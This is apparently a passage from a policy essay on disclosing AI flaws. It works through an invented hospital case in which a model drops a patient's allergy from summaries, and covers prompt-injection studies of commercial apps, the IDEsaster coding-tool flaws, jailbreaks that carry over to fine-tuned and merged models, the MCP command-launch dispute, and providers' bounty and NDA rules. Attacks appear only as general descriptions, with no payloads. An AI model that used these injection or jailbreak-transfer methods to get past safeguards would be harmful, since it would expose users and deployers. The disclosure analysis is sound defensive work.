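Each test may use a different company's service under a different contract. The hospital's permission to test its own product doesn't extend to the cloud platform or to a competitor's product. Terms of service often restrict bypassing safeguards, sending large volumes of automated requests, or reverse engineering, but the wording varies, so the researcher has to read the current version. The allergy tests only repeat an ordinary request, so they are less likely to break such rules than jailbreak tests. Sending a real patient's letter to another host could breach the patient's privacy, so the letters should describe invented patients. Changing the product's instructions or permissions usually requires the integrator's help.

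Some providers make exceptions for approved testers. *Permission Denied* notes that enrolled organisations get more permissive access for verified security work. This helps with testing the model, but the hospital's product may have only ordinary access, so a researcher with special access should repeat the important tests without it.

Longpre and colleagues consider safe harbour protections essential. They shield good-faith researchers from legal action or loss of access. Without these protections, a careful researcher might stop after reproducing the failure in the product and leave the rest of the diagnosis to the companies.

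### Diagnosing the missing allergy

The invented failure in the hospital example resembles ones that clinicians have found in real products. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) cites an evaluation of 147 AI-generated chart summaries in which clinicians flagged 46 omissions and only 5 hallucinations (statements that the patient's record did not support). *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of three commercial products that draft notes from consultations, in which the largest group of errors was missing or incorrect information about allergies and medication.

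Suppose the hospital gives the researcher a test account and the software firm agrees to help. The researcher writes a letter about an invented patient who is allergic to penicillin, then makes a copy with the same words in a plain layout. The firm confirms from its logs that the text sent to the model includes the allergy.

To score the summaries reliably, a person can read each one and look for the penicillin allergy, since that is the only fact to check. Asking another AI model whether anything is missing would be a poor choice. Fox and colleagues gave AI judges pairs of notes that differed only by one missing fact, and the judges gave the incomplete note a lower score in only 50% to 63% of pairs, where 50% is chance. Listing the facts first and checking for each one improved detection. The judges did much better when the error was something added or altered.

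With the plain layout, the allergy appears in every summary. The table gives the results for the unusual layout (all figures are invented).

| Test | Summaries without the allergy, out of 60 |
|---|---|
| The hospital's product | 24 |
| The same model through its provider's interface | 22 |
| The same model on another host | 25 |
| Another product on the same model | 0 |
| Another provider's model | 0 |
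| The hospital's product, with an added instruction to list every allergy | 9 |
| The hospital's product, with an added check against the patient's record | 0 |

The counts of 24, 22 and 25 are close enough for chance to explain the differences. Removing the product and changing the host made no clear difference, so the model causes the omission. The plain letters show that the layout triggers it. The other provider's model either doesn't have the flaw or fails so rarely that 60 runs would probably miss it.

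The other product on the same model produces no faulty summaries. Its maker explains that the product compares each draft with the allergy list in the patient's record and adds anything missing. The model still makes the mistake there, but the product corrects it before a doctor sees the summary. The hospital's product has no such check, and its failures stop when the software firm adds one. The model therefore causes the omission, and the missing check in the hospital's product lets it reach the ward.

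The model provider can retrain the model, and the software firm can add the check, probably much sooner. The extra instruction is a weaker mitigation because 9 summaries still omitted the allergy.

Comparing the summary with the old record can also fail if the patient developed the allergy recently, because the referral letter may be the only document that mentions it. The firm would then have to compare the summary with the letter itself. Lin and colleagues built a detector that flags important sentences in a patient's notes that are missing from the summary. It took less than 20 seconds and cost between $0.03 and $0.13 per summary, so a check of this kind seems affordable. But it would not catch every omission. The better of the two working methods that Fox and colleagues tested flagged only 36.9% of the notes with omissions.

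### Tests of commercial products

Prompt injection uses text to make a model follow an attacker's instructions instead of the product's. In an early test across many companies' products, Liu, Deng and colleagues found that 31 of 36 applications built on language models were susceptible (*Prompt Injection attack against LLM-integrated Applications*, 2023). Ten vendors confirmed the findings, including Notion, whose product had more than 20 million users.

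The five applications that resisted did so for different reasons. Three used specialised models instead of general-purpose ones. One parsed and reformatted the model's output in several stages before showing it to the user, and the fifth combined a language model with a text-to-speech model. Both the choice of model and the software around it could therefore affect the outcome. Liu and colleagues tested the applications without access to their instructions or underlying models. They found 31 vulnerable applications, some of which may have shared a model.

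The researchers ran each attack only five times to avoid misusing the services. Most successful attacks worked all five times, but some worked only once. An attack that succeeds 20% of the time has about a one-in-three chance of failing five times in a row, so the total could be an undercount.

A more recent case shows how a researcher could mistake a product flaw for a model flaw. In research called IDEsaster, Ari Marzouk spent six months examining coding tools that put an AI agent inside a programmer's editor. The Hacker News (2025) reported more than 30 vulnerabilities, 24 of them with CVE IDs. According to Tom's Hardware's *Critical flaws found in AI development tools are dubbed an 'IDEsaster'*, every tool Marzouk tested was vulnerable, including GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code. AWS issued security advisories. The CVE IDs show that those vulnerabilities were publicly catalogued,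 but not how many the vendors have fixed.

Tom's Hardware locates the core problem in how the agents interacted with features that code editors had long before anyone connected an AI agent to them. If a researcher had tried only other products and other models, the failure would have appeared everywhere, and a flaw common to all the models would have seemed the obvious explanation. Changing the agent's tools and permissions would have been more informative than changing the model. It would also have pointed to the integrators, who had connected the agent to the editor and could act soonest. For Claude Code, Anthropic is both the integrator and the model provider, but a report about the editor's features still needs to reach the product's engineers.

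### When each party could have prevented the harm

The IDEsaster attacks combined prompt injection with legitimate features of the editors. Either a model that ignored the injected instructions or an editor that restricted what the agent could do would have stopped them. CERT/CC's definition of a vulnerability allows for such cases. *On Managing Vulnerabilities in AI/ML Systems* (Spring, Galyardt and colleagues, 2020) quotes the definition, in which causes can include "unexpected interactions between systems" as well as software defects and design decisions.

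The hospital's problem is also a mixed fault. The provider's model misread an ordinary letter, and the software firm didn't run a simple check that would have caught the missing allergy. The hospital's doctors could also have opened the letter. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* treats verifying the summary as the physician's responsibility, given the current state of the technology. But a summary is useful mainly because it saves the doctor from reading everything, so relying on the doctor to find what it left out seems a weak safeguard.

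Sometimes the failure appears only when the product and the model are combined. Suppose the product limits summaries to 100 words, and its model omits allergies only under that limit. The bare model passes without the limit, and another provider's model passes even with it. Changing either the instruction or the model removes the failure, so two people who each test only one of these changes could blame different companies. The researcher has to test each model both with and without the limit.

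Even if one party fixes the flaw, the other may still need to act. In *The Stochastic Deputy*, tests of Anthropic's models alone suggested that models resisted attacks well. Tests of older GPT and Gemini models suggested the opposite, but newer GPT models did much better than the older ones. If the model provider corrects the allergy flaw, a later release could bring it back, or the software firm might switch to another model that has it. The firm's check would still work in either case.

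## Does software supply-chain practice work when deployers cannot patch the model?

In the invented hospital example, the researcher used tests to trace the missing allergy warnings to the model. CERT/CC's advice on shared components assumes that the component's maker can supply a fix and that downstream vendors can pass it on. The table shows how well the assumptions behind that advice hold for a software library, a hosted model (one that runs on someone else's servers), and an open-weight model.

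| Assumption | Software library | Hosted model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| There is a distinct fix | Usually some changed lines of code | Retraining, which may change other behaviour too | Retraining, then a new release of the weights |
| Someone can check the fix | Yes, by reading the code and rerunning a test | Only by running many tests | Only by running many tests, though on a copy that stays the same |
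| Downstream firms choose when to install it | Yes | Often not | Yes, and some never will |
| Everyone knows which version they run | Usually | Not always, since a model can change under the same name | Yes for the original weights, less often for modified copies |
| The supplier agrees that there is a fault | Usually, once it sees a working attack | Depends on what the provider meant the model to do | Depends on the same thing, and the provider may leave safeguards to others |

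### Repairing a hosted model

Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024), in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, point out that model flaws lack the clear remedies that ordinary software flaws have. The developer may have to retrain the model, change its architecture or redefine its purpose. In their example, a vendor learns little from a report that its spam filter missed one email, because everyone expects a few misses. A report of an easy way to get past the filter is much more useful, but the vendor may have to do more than add examples to its training data.

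The allergy report is useful because an ordinary letter template triggers the failure in more than a third of runs. Even so, if the provider only added the researcher's letters to the training data, the model might learn to read those letters but still misread a slightly different layout.

Nobody can confirm the repair by reading the weights, so someone has to repeat the tests, and this takes far more runs than the diagnosis did. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1%, a tester needs about 300 runs without a failure, and to be equally confident that it is below 0.1%, about 3,000. The results apply only to the layouts tested.

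Once the provider has a corrected model, a host can switch all its customers to it at once. Companies that install their own updates can be much slower. Münch's *The Disclosure Vacuum Is a Remediation Vacuum in Disguise* describes a vulnerability in Flowise, an open-source tool for building AI agents, that let attackers run their own code on the server. It had the maximum severity score of 10.0. Flowise's maintainers released a fix in September 2025, but in April 2026 researchers confirmed that attackers were exploiting the vulnerability.

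However, a sudden switch can break products. The software firm wrote its instructions for the old model and tested its product with that model. Suppose the new model puts allergies under a different heading, but the firm's code still looks for the old heading. The hospital could then lose the warnings that the update was meant to restore. With a library, the firm could have tested the new version before switching. Some hosts let customers stay on a dated version of a model, which gives the firm time to test but leaves the flaw in place until it switches.

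The firm may not know that the model has changed. Cattell and colleagues say that end users of hosted models can't readily see which version they are using, and that a problem can't be reproduced once the provider has fixed it. Unless the researcher kept good records, it may then be hard to show that the flaw ever existed. The hospital also needs to know which of last month's summaries to check again.

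A later version of a model can bring a flaw back, so *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* proposes that providers store the samples from every accepted report and rerun them periodically. *Pattern Enhanced Multi-Turn Jailbreaking* (2025), which tested jailbreaks spread over several turns of conversation, found that models from the same family tended to have similar weaknesses. Among GPT models, the correlation was around 0.9 for most of the combinations tested. But Llama 3 8B was more vulnerable than the two Llama 2 models tested. Similar scores don't prove that two models have the same underlying fault, but they are a good reason to retest after every upgrade.

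### Repairing a model that others have copied

A company that downloads an open-weight model can use it unchanged or build a new model from it. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), a study of models on the sharing platform Hugging Face, counts a model as derived if its developer started with another model's weights and trained them further, merged them with other models, or quantised them (stored them less precisely to save memory). Using the same architecture or code isn't enough. The original model's name may appear in the model card (the maker's published description), the code repository or a paper.

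If the provider releases corrected weights, a company with an unmodified copy can replace it. A company that has fine-tuned its copy by training it further on its own data usually can't just swap in the new weights, because it would lose that training. It has to fine-tune the corrected model and test it again. A small firm may no longer have the data, the money or the employee who did the original fine-tuning.

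But first the company has to find out whether its model inherited the flaw. In *One Leak Away*, Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025) measured how often jailbreaks carry over from a parent model to its descendants. They fine-tuned each of eight chat models, including versions of Llama, Qwen and Gemma, on five datasets covering general instructions, programming and mathematics. They then developed attacks with full access to the parent but no access to the target descendant. They used 100 harmful requests and counted a success only if an AI classifier judged that the same prompt had worked on both models.

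A standard attack developed on the parent succeeded in 9.4% to 39.6% of attempts, averaged over each parent's five descendants. The researchers' own attack, built to transfer to descendants, succeeded in 62.6% to 89.0%. To design it for one descendant, they studied the parent's other four, looking for patterns inside the parent model that predicted which prompts would transfer.

The standard attack's figures of 9.4% to 39.6% are low partly because they count prompts that didn't work on the parent as failures. The share of working jailbreaks that the descendants inherited could therefore be considerably higher. Still, a researcher with a jailbreak for the parent can't assume that it works on a particular descendant.

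The tailored attack also worked after other kinds of modification. On models further trained on human feedback, it succeeded 54% to 76% of the time, compared with 62% to 83% without that training. Quantisation made little difference. *A Single Suffix to Break Them All* (2026) reports similar persistence in merged models, which combine the weights of several models. The researchers developed their attack using only one merging method, but it worked on models produced by six.

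Tan and colleagues also developed a defence: the company secretly rearranges the parent model's weights, without changing its answers, before fine-tuning it. On four model families, this reduced the tailored attack's success rate from 67–89% to 18–31%. The researchers acknowledge that an attacker with access to the protected weights might get around the defence. A company with a finished product would also have to fine-tune its model again to use it.

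All of these descendants were made for the experiments, but *Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, 2026) tested models that other people had published. One group included seven fine-tuned models from the Llama-3.2-1B family and the base model, which had not had Meta's instruction training. On average, the group scored 4.9 points lower than Meta's instruction-trained model on refusing harmful requests. The seven fine-tuned models ranged from 14.2 points worse to 6.2 points better. A fine-tuned model can therefore have weaknesses that its parent never had, and the parent's maker would have no reason to look for them.

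Han and Takahashi then tried something close to a library patch. They found a pattern of internal activity associated with safe behaviour in the original model and packaged it as a small add-on that works across that model's family. An operator can load it without retraining and remove it if it causes trouble. In the Llama group, the add-on raised the safety score by about 8.5 points, more than the models had lost. It recovered about 55% of the loss in an average of safety, resistance to cyber misuse, needless refusals and general ability.

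In a group of Qwen models, the patch recovered about 36%, with a sharper trade-off between safety and needless refusals. Han and Takahashi don't claim that it withstands attackers who adapt to it. Because it targets harmful requests, there is no reason to expect it to restore a missing allergy. For jailbreaks, though, one patch for a whole family of models seems promising, provided that the operators hear about it.

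Evidence from a simpler problem suggests that many deployers won't act. Some model files can run hidden code when a program loads them, and a safer format called SafeTensors avoids this. Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, traced 16,977 Hugging Face models that a security database had flagged for unsafe files, backdoors or dangerous operations at runtime. They found that 5,040 public code repositories referred to 3,757 of these models, though some of the 3,757 were only for testing software.

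Of the flagged models, 136 had descendants, 419 in total. The database had also flagged 43 of the descendants, or about 10%. The true share could be higher, because scanners often hadn't checked the descendants. One flagged model, which classifies the sentiment of a text, had more than 655,000 downloads and 24 descendants. Only four of the 24 had moved to the safer format, even though the flaw had a public warning and a well-defined fix, which is more than most model flaws have. Nguyen and colleagues also looked for recurring patterns in how developers used the flagged models, and found no evidence in any of these patterns that developers verified where a model came from.

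### CVE IDs and lists of components

A company with hundreds of software products can't read every security advisory, so it relies on records that computers can match. CVE Numbering Authorities assign CVE IDs to vulnerabilities. Guidance reported by CPO Magazine recommends publishing advisories in the Common Security Advisory Framework, a standard machine-readable format. A software bill of materials (SBOM) lists a product's components, usually with their versions. If an advisory names a component on that list, the company knows the product may be affected.

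Software supply-chain practice may not work when deployers cannot patch the model, because a product can contain a vulnerable component without being vulnerable itself. Vendors can publish a VEX (Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange) statement, which classifies the product as affected, not affected, fixed or under investigation.

CVE records were designed for software, and it isn't obvious what a CVE ID for a model flaw should refer to. In 2021, Spring and colleagues, who worked at CERT/CC's parent institute, summarised CVE IDs as covering vulnerabilities in protocols and in the implementation of products, but not broad categories of vulnerability, individual instances or configuration errors. They asked whether an ID for a machine-learning flaw should belong to the learning algorithm or to the trained model.

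An ID for the algorithm could apply to so many products that a match would be almost useless to a company. An ID for the trained model would be more useful, but it would not settle whether the ID also covers models derived from it. FIRST's advice that vendors share one ID applies to unmodified code. A fine-tuned model has different weights from its parent, so someone would have to test it to learn whether the ID applies.

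Flaws in machine-learning systems have not consistently received CVE IDs. In 2024, Cattell and colleagues described two that did. One was in an email filter from the security company Proofpoint, whose interface returned enough information for outsiders to build a copy of the filter's model. The mitigation limited what the interface returned. The other allowed an attacker to run code remotely through a language model. Researchers who found a way past Cylance's malware detector got a CERT/CC vulnerability note but no CVE ID. CVE IDs for hosted services were rare.

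AI-related CVE IDs have become much more common since then. The IDEsaster research on coding tools alone led to 24, but those were for vulnerabilities in products, to which the existing rules apply more easily.

In the hospital example, the software firm could list the hosted model in its SBOM, but the listed name might not identify the model that answers a request. The provider can change the model served under that name or, as *Permission Denied* found, send some requests to a fallback model. A VEX statement would be more informative. The other product on the same model already compares each summary with the patient's record, so its maker could reasonably declare it "not affected" by the allergy flaw. The maker would have to retest the product whenever the model changed, because a new version might fail in a way the comparison doesn't catch.

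### The dispute over the Model Context Protocol

A good fix and complete records are of little use if the supplier doesn't think anything is wrong. In 2026 the security company OX Security and Anthropic disagreed about whether the Model Context Protocol (MCP), Anthropic's standard for connecting AI applications to tools and data, had a flaw. MCP is code rather than a model, so Anthropic could have changed future versions without retraining anything.

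An application often connects to a tool through a small program called an MCP server. MCP's local-launch method, STDIO, lets the application start that program on its own machine by running a command from its settings, then exchange text with it. If an attacker can change the settings, for example through a web form the developer left open, the machine may run the attacker's command. According to Patch Day Alert's *Anthropic's MCP gives every downstream app unauthenticated RCE*, Anthropic's official toolkits for Python, TypeScript, Java and Rust all pass on the command without checking it.

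OX contacted Anthropic on 7 January 2026, according to flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*, a blog post critical of Anthropic. Anthropic replied that this was explicitly how such servers work and that "we believe that this design does represent a secure default." Claw Times, citing Infosecurity Magazine and The Register, adds that Anthropic considered developers responsible for cleaning the input.

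Other suppliers gave similar answers. LangChain, which makes a toolkit for building AI applications, said application authors must check input from untrusted sources. The maintainers of FastMCP, a toolkit for building MCP servers, said they didn't consider the behaviour a vulnerability because the specification calls for it. According to flyingpenguin, Google treated the problem in its Gemini command-line tool as a known issue, with no CVE ID and no fix.

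OX instead reported the flaw to the makers of downstream products. Claw Times reports that more than 30 disclosures led to more than 10 CVE IDs of high or critical severity. One of them, CVE-2026-30615, covers an attack on the coding tool Windsurf that required no click from the user. Patch Day Alert counts at least 14 CVE IDs across six platforms, and none for the protocol. The two CVE totals are compatible because the Claw Times figure includes only the more serious vulnerabilities, but both come from OX's own work.

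The number of exposed machines is less certain. According to flyingpenguin, OX confirmed 7,374 vulnerable public servers and estimated that more than 200,000 were exposed. The headline figure of 200,000 is that estimate, about 27 times the confirmed number.

Anthropic reasonably argues that this feature is meant to launch programs. The toolkit can't distinguish a command typed by the user from one typed by an attacker, because only the application has information about where the command came from. A toolkit that blocked unfamiliar commands could also break legitimate servers, because developers write new ones all the time.

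The counterargument is that so many developers made the same mistake. If Anthropic had required approval for new commands by default, or restricted which programs the toolkits could launch, it might have protected many products at once, including ones that OX never examined. The downstream CVE IDs are good evidence that the design is easy to use unsafely, though they don't prove that the protocol is defective. Even if the application developers were at fault, a safer default seems worth some inconvenience to them.

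The disagreement also affects who gets a warning. If the protocol itself is vulnerable, a single CVE ID can cover everyone using the affected design. If each developer made a separate mistake, each product needs its own ID, which can be assigned only after someone finds the mistake. With a single ID for the protocol, a company whose SBOM lists an official MCP toolkit would get a match. Currently, it gets one only if OX or someone else has examined a product it uses.

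### Whether AI flaws need their own process

Cattell and colleagues think AI flaws need their own disclosure process, which they call Coordinated Flaw Disclosure (CFD). They define a flaw as unexpected behaviour outside the intent and scope of a model's design. They argue that existing disclosure practice suits such flaws poorly because models are expected to make some mistakes, and many serious problems, such as bias, aren't security vulnerabilities. Sometimes the vendor is also the only party that can verify a report.

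Under CFD, the vendor publishes an extended model card that describes what the system is for and what its known limits are. A report then goes through these steps:

1. The submitter sends sample inputs, the unwanted outputs, and an explanation of how they conflict with the card.
2. The vendor checks that the samples support the claim.
3. The vendor decides whether the behaviour is within the card's scope and violates its stated intent. It can ask for more data if the samples seem unrepresentative.
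4. If the vendor rejects the report for any reason, the submitter can appeal to an independent panel.

The panel can examine the vendor's confidential data without showing it to the submitter. If the model provider claimed that the researcher's 60 letters were unusual and that the model rarely omitted allergies in practice, the panel could ask for the provider's test results and judge the claim. Cattell and colleagues say that in ordinary disclosure, a researcher whose report the vendor rejects can only publish it and argue the case in public.

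The model card might not mention medical summaries, since a general-purpose model has countless uses. Under CFD's "common use" rule, a purpose becomes part of the card's scope once enough people use the model for it, even if the provider never planned for it. Cattell and colleagues do not set this threshold. Hospitals might be a small fraction of a model's customers, so a threshold based on the share of users could exclude them, while one based on the number of deployments might not.

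The main weakness of CFD is that the vendor writes the card. The vendor can exclude known problems that it can't or doesn't intend to resolve within the next year, which leaves the panel little to enforce. Cattell and colleagues compare Llama 2, which has an extensive card, with a Mistral model that developers are supposed to fine-tune and build into other systems. The Mistral model's card is so sparse that many flaws would not be reportable. CFD might not have settled the MCP dispute either, since Anthropic could have pointed to a specification that describes the behaviour. CFD's steps for handling a report also give no role to the companies that built products on the model.

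CFD was largely untested when Cattell and colleagues proposed it. In AI Village's *Coordinated Flaws Enumeration*, Cattell describes it as the minimum set of changes needed to reuse the CVE process for machine learning, and says a public AI model testing exercise would try out some of it. Described that way, his proposal is fairly close to the position of people who want to adapt existing practice.

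CERT/CC is in that second group and handles AI reports through its existing process. Lauren McIlvenny, who leads threat analysis at its parent institute, told Carnegie Mellon University that AI researchers should learn security practice and change it where necessary. *Vulnerability Disclosure and Management for AI/ML Systems*, a Stanford working paper, recommends applying existing disclosure policy to AI, partly because many organisations don't realise that their AI systems are vulnerable. In *HackerOne Joins Call for Action on AI Third-Party Evaluation and Flaw Disclosure*, Cohen and Sherrets say that security's methods could be adapted for AI flaws, though their employer runs disclosure programmes and would benefit from this.

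Münch gives a practical reason to keep the existing process, arguing that most vulnerabilities in AI agents are familiar software faults in new kinds of components. That description fits Flowise and many of the products OX examined. A separate system for AI could delay reports of these faults if recipients first have to decide whether the problem counts as "AI". But his argument doesn't help much with the allergy flaw, which involves no faulty line of code and no attacker.

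For flaws in a model's behaviour, the existing process needs some of what CFD adds, such as storing the samples and rerunning them to check a fix and notice if the flaw returns. CSET's *Securing AI* makes a related suggestion about security, that people disclosing machine-learning vulnerabilities should try harder to include exploits, because published attacks often ignore real-world obstacles. For the allergy flaw, the equivalent would be a set of realistic referral letters about invented patients. None of this requires a new institution, though an appeal panel would.

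CERT/CC has the advantage of already contacting integrators as well as vendors. Even if the provider had no fix, CERT/CC could publish a note about the allergy flaw that named the model and recommended checking summaries against the original letters. The software firm could act on that advice the same day. A company running a fine-tuned copy would also need to know which model its copy came from, and it would need the test letters to check whether the copy had inherited the flaw.

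## Will the model provider accept the report, and may the researcher then tell others?

Once the researcher in the hospital example has traced the flaw to the model, the next step is to find the provider's published disclosure policy, which says what outsiders can report, where to send it and whom else they may tell. A company with a vulnerability disclosure programme accepts reports without paying for them, while one with a bug bounty pays for those it considers valid.

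### What AI companies accept

Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined the policies of 264 companies that build products with substantial AI capabilities. They took the companies from product lists by Gartner, a market analysis firm, and classified each one by its main product. They looked for reporting channels on bug bounty platforms, in web search results, on the companies' own sites, and in security.txt files, which websites publish to tell researchers where to report problems.

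Piao and colleagues found no reporting channel at 96 of the companies (36%), not even a security email address. About 40% ran a bug bounty and 16% ran an unpaid programme. The remaining 21 companies gave only an address or similar contact. Piao and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed some channels, but a researcher trying to report a flaw would probably miss them too.

Only 48 companies (18%) mentioned AI flaws or AI products in their policies. The table shows how often those policies accepted some of the main types of flaw. Model extraction means building a copy of a model from its answers.

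| Type of flaw | Policies that accept it | Policies that exclude it | Share that accept it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model extraction | 9 | 1 | 90% |
| Adversarial examples | 4 | 1 | 80% |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 | 71% |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 | 45% |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 | 27% |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 | 14% |

These shares cover only the policies that name the flaw, so they are based on small numbers. Only three of the 264 companies expressly accepted reports of jailbreaks, and one more would have raised the share from 27% to 33%.

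A summary that leaves out the allergy warning is closest to harmful output, a category of report that slightly less than half of the relevant policies accept. If the provider treats the omission as a hallucination, it is much less likely to accept the report.

Companies were most willing to accept AI flaws that they could describe as ordinary security failures, such as one customer gaining access to another's data. Of the 32 times policies mentioned such flaws, 29 (91%) put them in scope. Some companies exclude prompt injection unless it has a serious effect, so a researcher reporting one should begin with what an attacker could do with it. This advice doesn't help with the allergy flaw, which involves no attacker.

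Eight companies said they excluded flaws because they had no demonstrated impact, which was the most common reason. Seven said the behaviour was expected, and five said they couldn't reproduce such flaws consistently. Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* explains that when a reported input doesn't produce the reported answer, staff can't tell whether they have made a mistake, the report is wrong, or the failure happens once in a hundred tries. The provider can use the researcher's count of 22 failures in 60 runs to estimate how many attempts it needs to reproduce the flaw.

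Model providers were easier to report to than other AI companies. Only 8% of them had no reporting channel, and 48% addressed AI in their policies. Of all the companies that mentioned AI vulnerabilities, 60% were model providers and 26% made generative AI applications. Application firms typically had a general security policy that didn't mention AI, so a researcher can't tell from the policy whether they accept AI reports, but they may still accept them. For example, the code editor Cursor's policy didn't mention AI vulnerabilities, yet Cursor had patched a prompt injection that let an attacker run code.

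Piao and colleagues left out smaller firms that add an off-the-shelf model to existing software. Their preliminary analysis suggests that such firms haven't yet addressed AI flaws in their policies. In the hospital example, both the software firm and the hospital probably belong to this group. To reach them, the researcher may have to write to a customer support address or ask for the staff responsible for patient safety.

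Most public incidents also stem from flaws that companies accept less readily. Among 320 incidents linked to companies in the study, discrimination and toxic content made up 26%, and failures of safety or capability another 25%. The incident database relies heavily on news reports, so it probably undercounts security breaches that get little publicity. Even so, a company's main reporting programme often doesn't accept reports of ordinary harmful answers.

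### Current rules at five model providers

Piao and colleagues revised their paper in January 2026, but the latest policy changes they recorded are from August 2025. Some of the largest providers have since added new reporting channels.

OpenAI had previously argued that model safety issues didn't suit a bug bounty because nobody could fix them directly. In March 2026, it launched a public Safety Bug Bounty for abuse and safety risks, including ones that don't qualify as security vulnerabilities (OpenAI, 2026). According to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*, the programme covers third-party prompt injection and data theft. OpenAI may also move a report between its safety and security programmes, which should help researchers who don't know which team to contact.

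A reported problem must lie in the design or implementation of an active OpenAI product, according to ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse*. If the hospital's product used an OpenAI model, the researcher should therefore report the failures seen through OpenAI's own interface as well as those in the hospital's product.

Google has a separate programme for abuse risks, which are product features that can cause unexpected damage when used in an unexpected way. Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* explain that such risks are often inherent to a feature, so Google may need to limit large-scale abuse rather than remove the feature. In July 2025, Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Bug Bounties for Model Vulnerabilities* listed prompt attacks, training data extraction and model theft, but not jailbreaks, among the reports Google accepted. Meta's bounties covered only privacy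 and security issues, such as extracting training data from a model.

A year later, little had changed for jailbreaks at either company, according to *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026). Rich Barton-Cooper is a research manager at MATS, a non-profit for AI safety research, and Adam Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for several developers. They found that Google, Meta and xAI (now called SpaceXAI) all excluded jailbreaks and problems with model content from their disclosure programmes.

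Google instead relies on reporting tools inside its products, so Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried them. One is a thumbs-down button with labels such as "Offensive/Unsafe", and users who click it get no acknowledgement. The other is a form for unlawful content, and Google doesn't promise to act on submissions. Neither has a place to describe how a jailbreak works. They would be even less useful in the hospital, where doctors see the software firm's product and would have a feedback button only if the firm had built one.

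xAI directs people with model issues to an email address. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper used it to report a universal jailbreak, a technique that defeats a model's safeguards across a wide range of harmful requests. He attached screenshots of several dangerous answers, including redacted evidence of step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. By the time he and Gleave published their essay in August 2026, he had received only an automated response.

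Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that fear of lawsuits may contribute to such silences, because a written record of a risk could later help plaintiffs prove negligence. They have no direct evidence that this explains xAI's silence. A small or disorganised safety team could also explain it, and someone at xAI may have read the report without replying. Whatever the reason, the reporter can't tell whether anyone is working on a fix, so he has no basis for agreeing on a publication date.

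Anthropic's rules depend on the reporting channel. The first row of the table comes from the May 2026 policy for Anthropic's security bug bounty, and the second from the *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026). The last row is based on Barton-Cooper and Gleave's description of a newer programme for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks.

| Anthropic's channel | What it accepts | Whom the reporter may tell |
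|---|---|---|
| Security bug bounty | Vulnerabilities in Anthropic's infrastructure and code | Other organisations about similar vulnerabilities in their services; anyone else after written confirmation from Anthropic |
| Model safety bug bounty | Universal jailbreaks that reveal detailed information about biological threats, from accepted applicants | Nobody without Anthropic's express consent, even after a fix |
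| Cyber jailbreak programme | Cyber jailbreaks in the model Claude Fable 5, from anyone | Other affected vendors; the public, once the reporter has agreed the timing with Anthropic |

The allergy flaw doesn't fit any of these programmes. In its security bounty policy, Anthropic asks people to email jailbreaks, hallucinations and similar problems to a separate address, with enough detail to replicate them. The researcher can't count on a reward for such a report. Anthropic also promises in the policy to acknowledge reports within three business days, though it isn't clear that this applies to problems outside the bounty's scope.

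### When a confidentiality agreement blocks a warning

Researchers must sign a non-disclosure agreement to join OpenAI's or Anthropic's bounty programme for jailbreaks involving biological and similar weapons. OpenAI's agreement covers all prompts, outputs, findings and communications, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave. Participants in Anthropic's programme may say publicly that it exists and that they belong to it, but they need permission to discuss jailbreaks, the test questions, the models or the safeguards.

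Suppose a researcher joins such a bounty and reports a jailbreak, then finds that it also works on a rival provider's model and in a chemistry tutoring product that another company has built on the first model. CERT/CC would want the rival and the tutoring company to hear about the problem if they could do something about it. The rival could block the jailbreak in its own model, and the tutoring company could add a filter or switch off the affected feature. But the researcher has promised not to tell anyone outside the programme.

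Barton-Cooper and Gleave say it is legally ambiguous whether a researcher may report a flaw to rival providers, since the agreements don't clearly permit it. A cautious researcher would have to wait for the first provider's permission before telling the others. This could most restrict reporting by the people who are best at finding jailbreaks that affect several models.

Under an embargo, the researcher could eventually publish if the provider stopped responding. An NDA that covers even resolved jailbreaks rules this out, and so removes most of the pressure that the prospect of publication puts on a slow provider.

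The provider is freer than the researcher to tell others about the flaw. Under the terms of its model safety bounty, Anthropic may share or publish the data that participants submit. It could therefore warn the tutoring company, but the researcher can't make it do so.

The security bounty's rules are looser but still leave a problem for application deployers. Anthropic says it will never try to stop researchers from reporting similar vulnerabilities in other organisations' services. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025) goes further and asks them to report separately to every affected AI service. But both policies also ask researchers not to tell third parties that a vulnerability in Anthropic's systems even exists without Anthropic's written permission.

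A rival provider with the same fault clearly has a "similar" vulnerability in its own service. It's less clear whether a firm that built a product on Claude does, because its service fails due to a flaw in Anthropic's model. In the hospital example, the researcher could tell the software firm that its product drops allergies and lacks a check against the patient's record, since those are facts about the firm's own product. But adding that Claude misreads a certain layout might count as revealing Anthropic's vulnerability. It's also uncertain whether these limits apply to a flaw that the same policy puts out of scope, so the researcher should ask.

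### Why providers want secrecy

Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept the best argument for confidentiality. If a researcher publishes a working jailbreak before the provider can block it, someone could use it to obtain dangerous information. Even after the provider blocks it, the jailbreak may still work on other models. That gives providers a good reason to keep the exact prompts and harmful answers private, perhaps for a long time.

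But it isn't a good reason to keep the prompts from another provider whose model has the same flaw. Barton-Cooper and Gleave conclude that the present agreements protect companies' reputations more than they protect the public. Under their proposal, providers could keep full prompts and harmful outputs confidential, but researchers could describe their work in general terms once the flaw is fixed or a set period has passed. They also want exceptions for reports to governments and other affected providers. These changes seem reasonable, because they keep the details an attacker needs confidential without hiding that the flaw exists.

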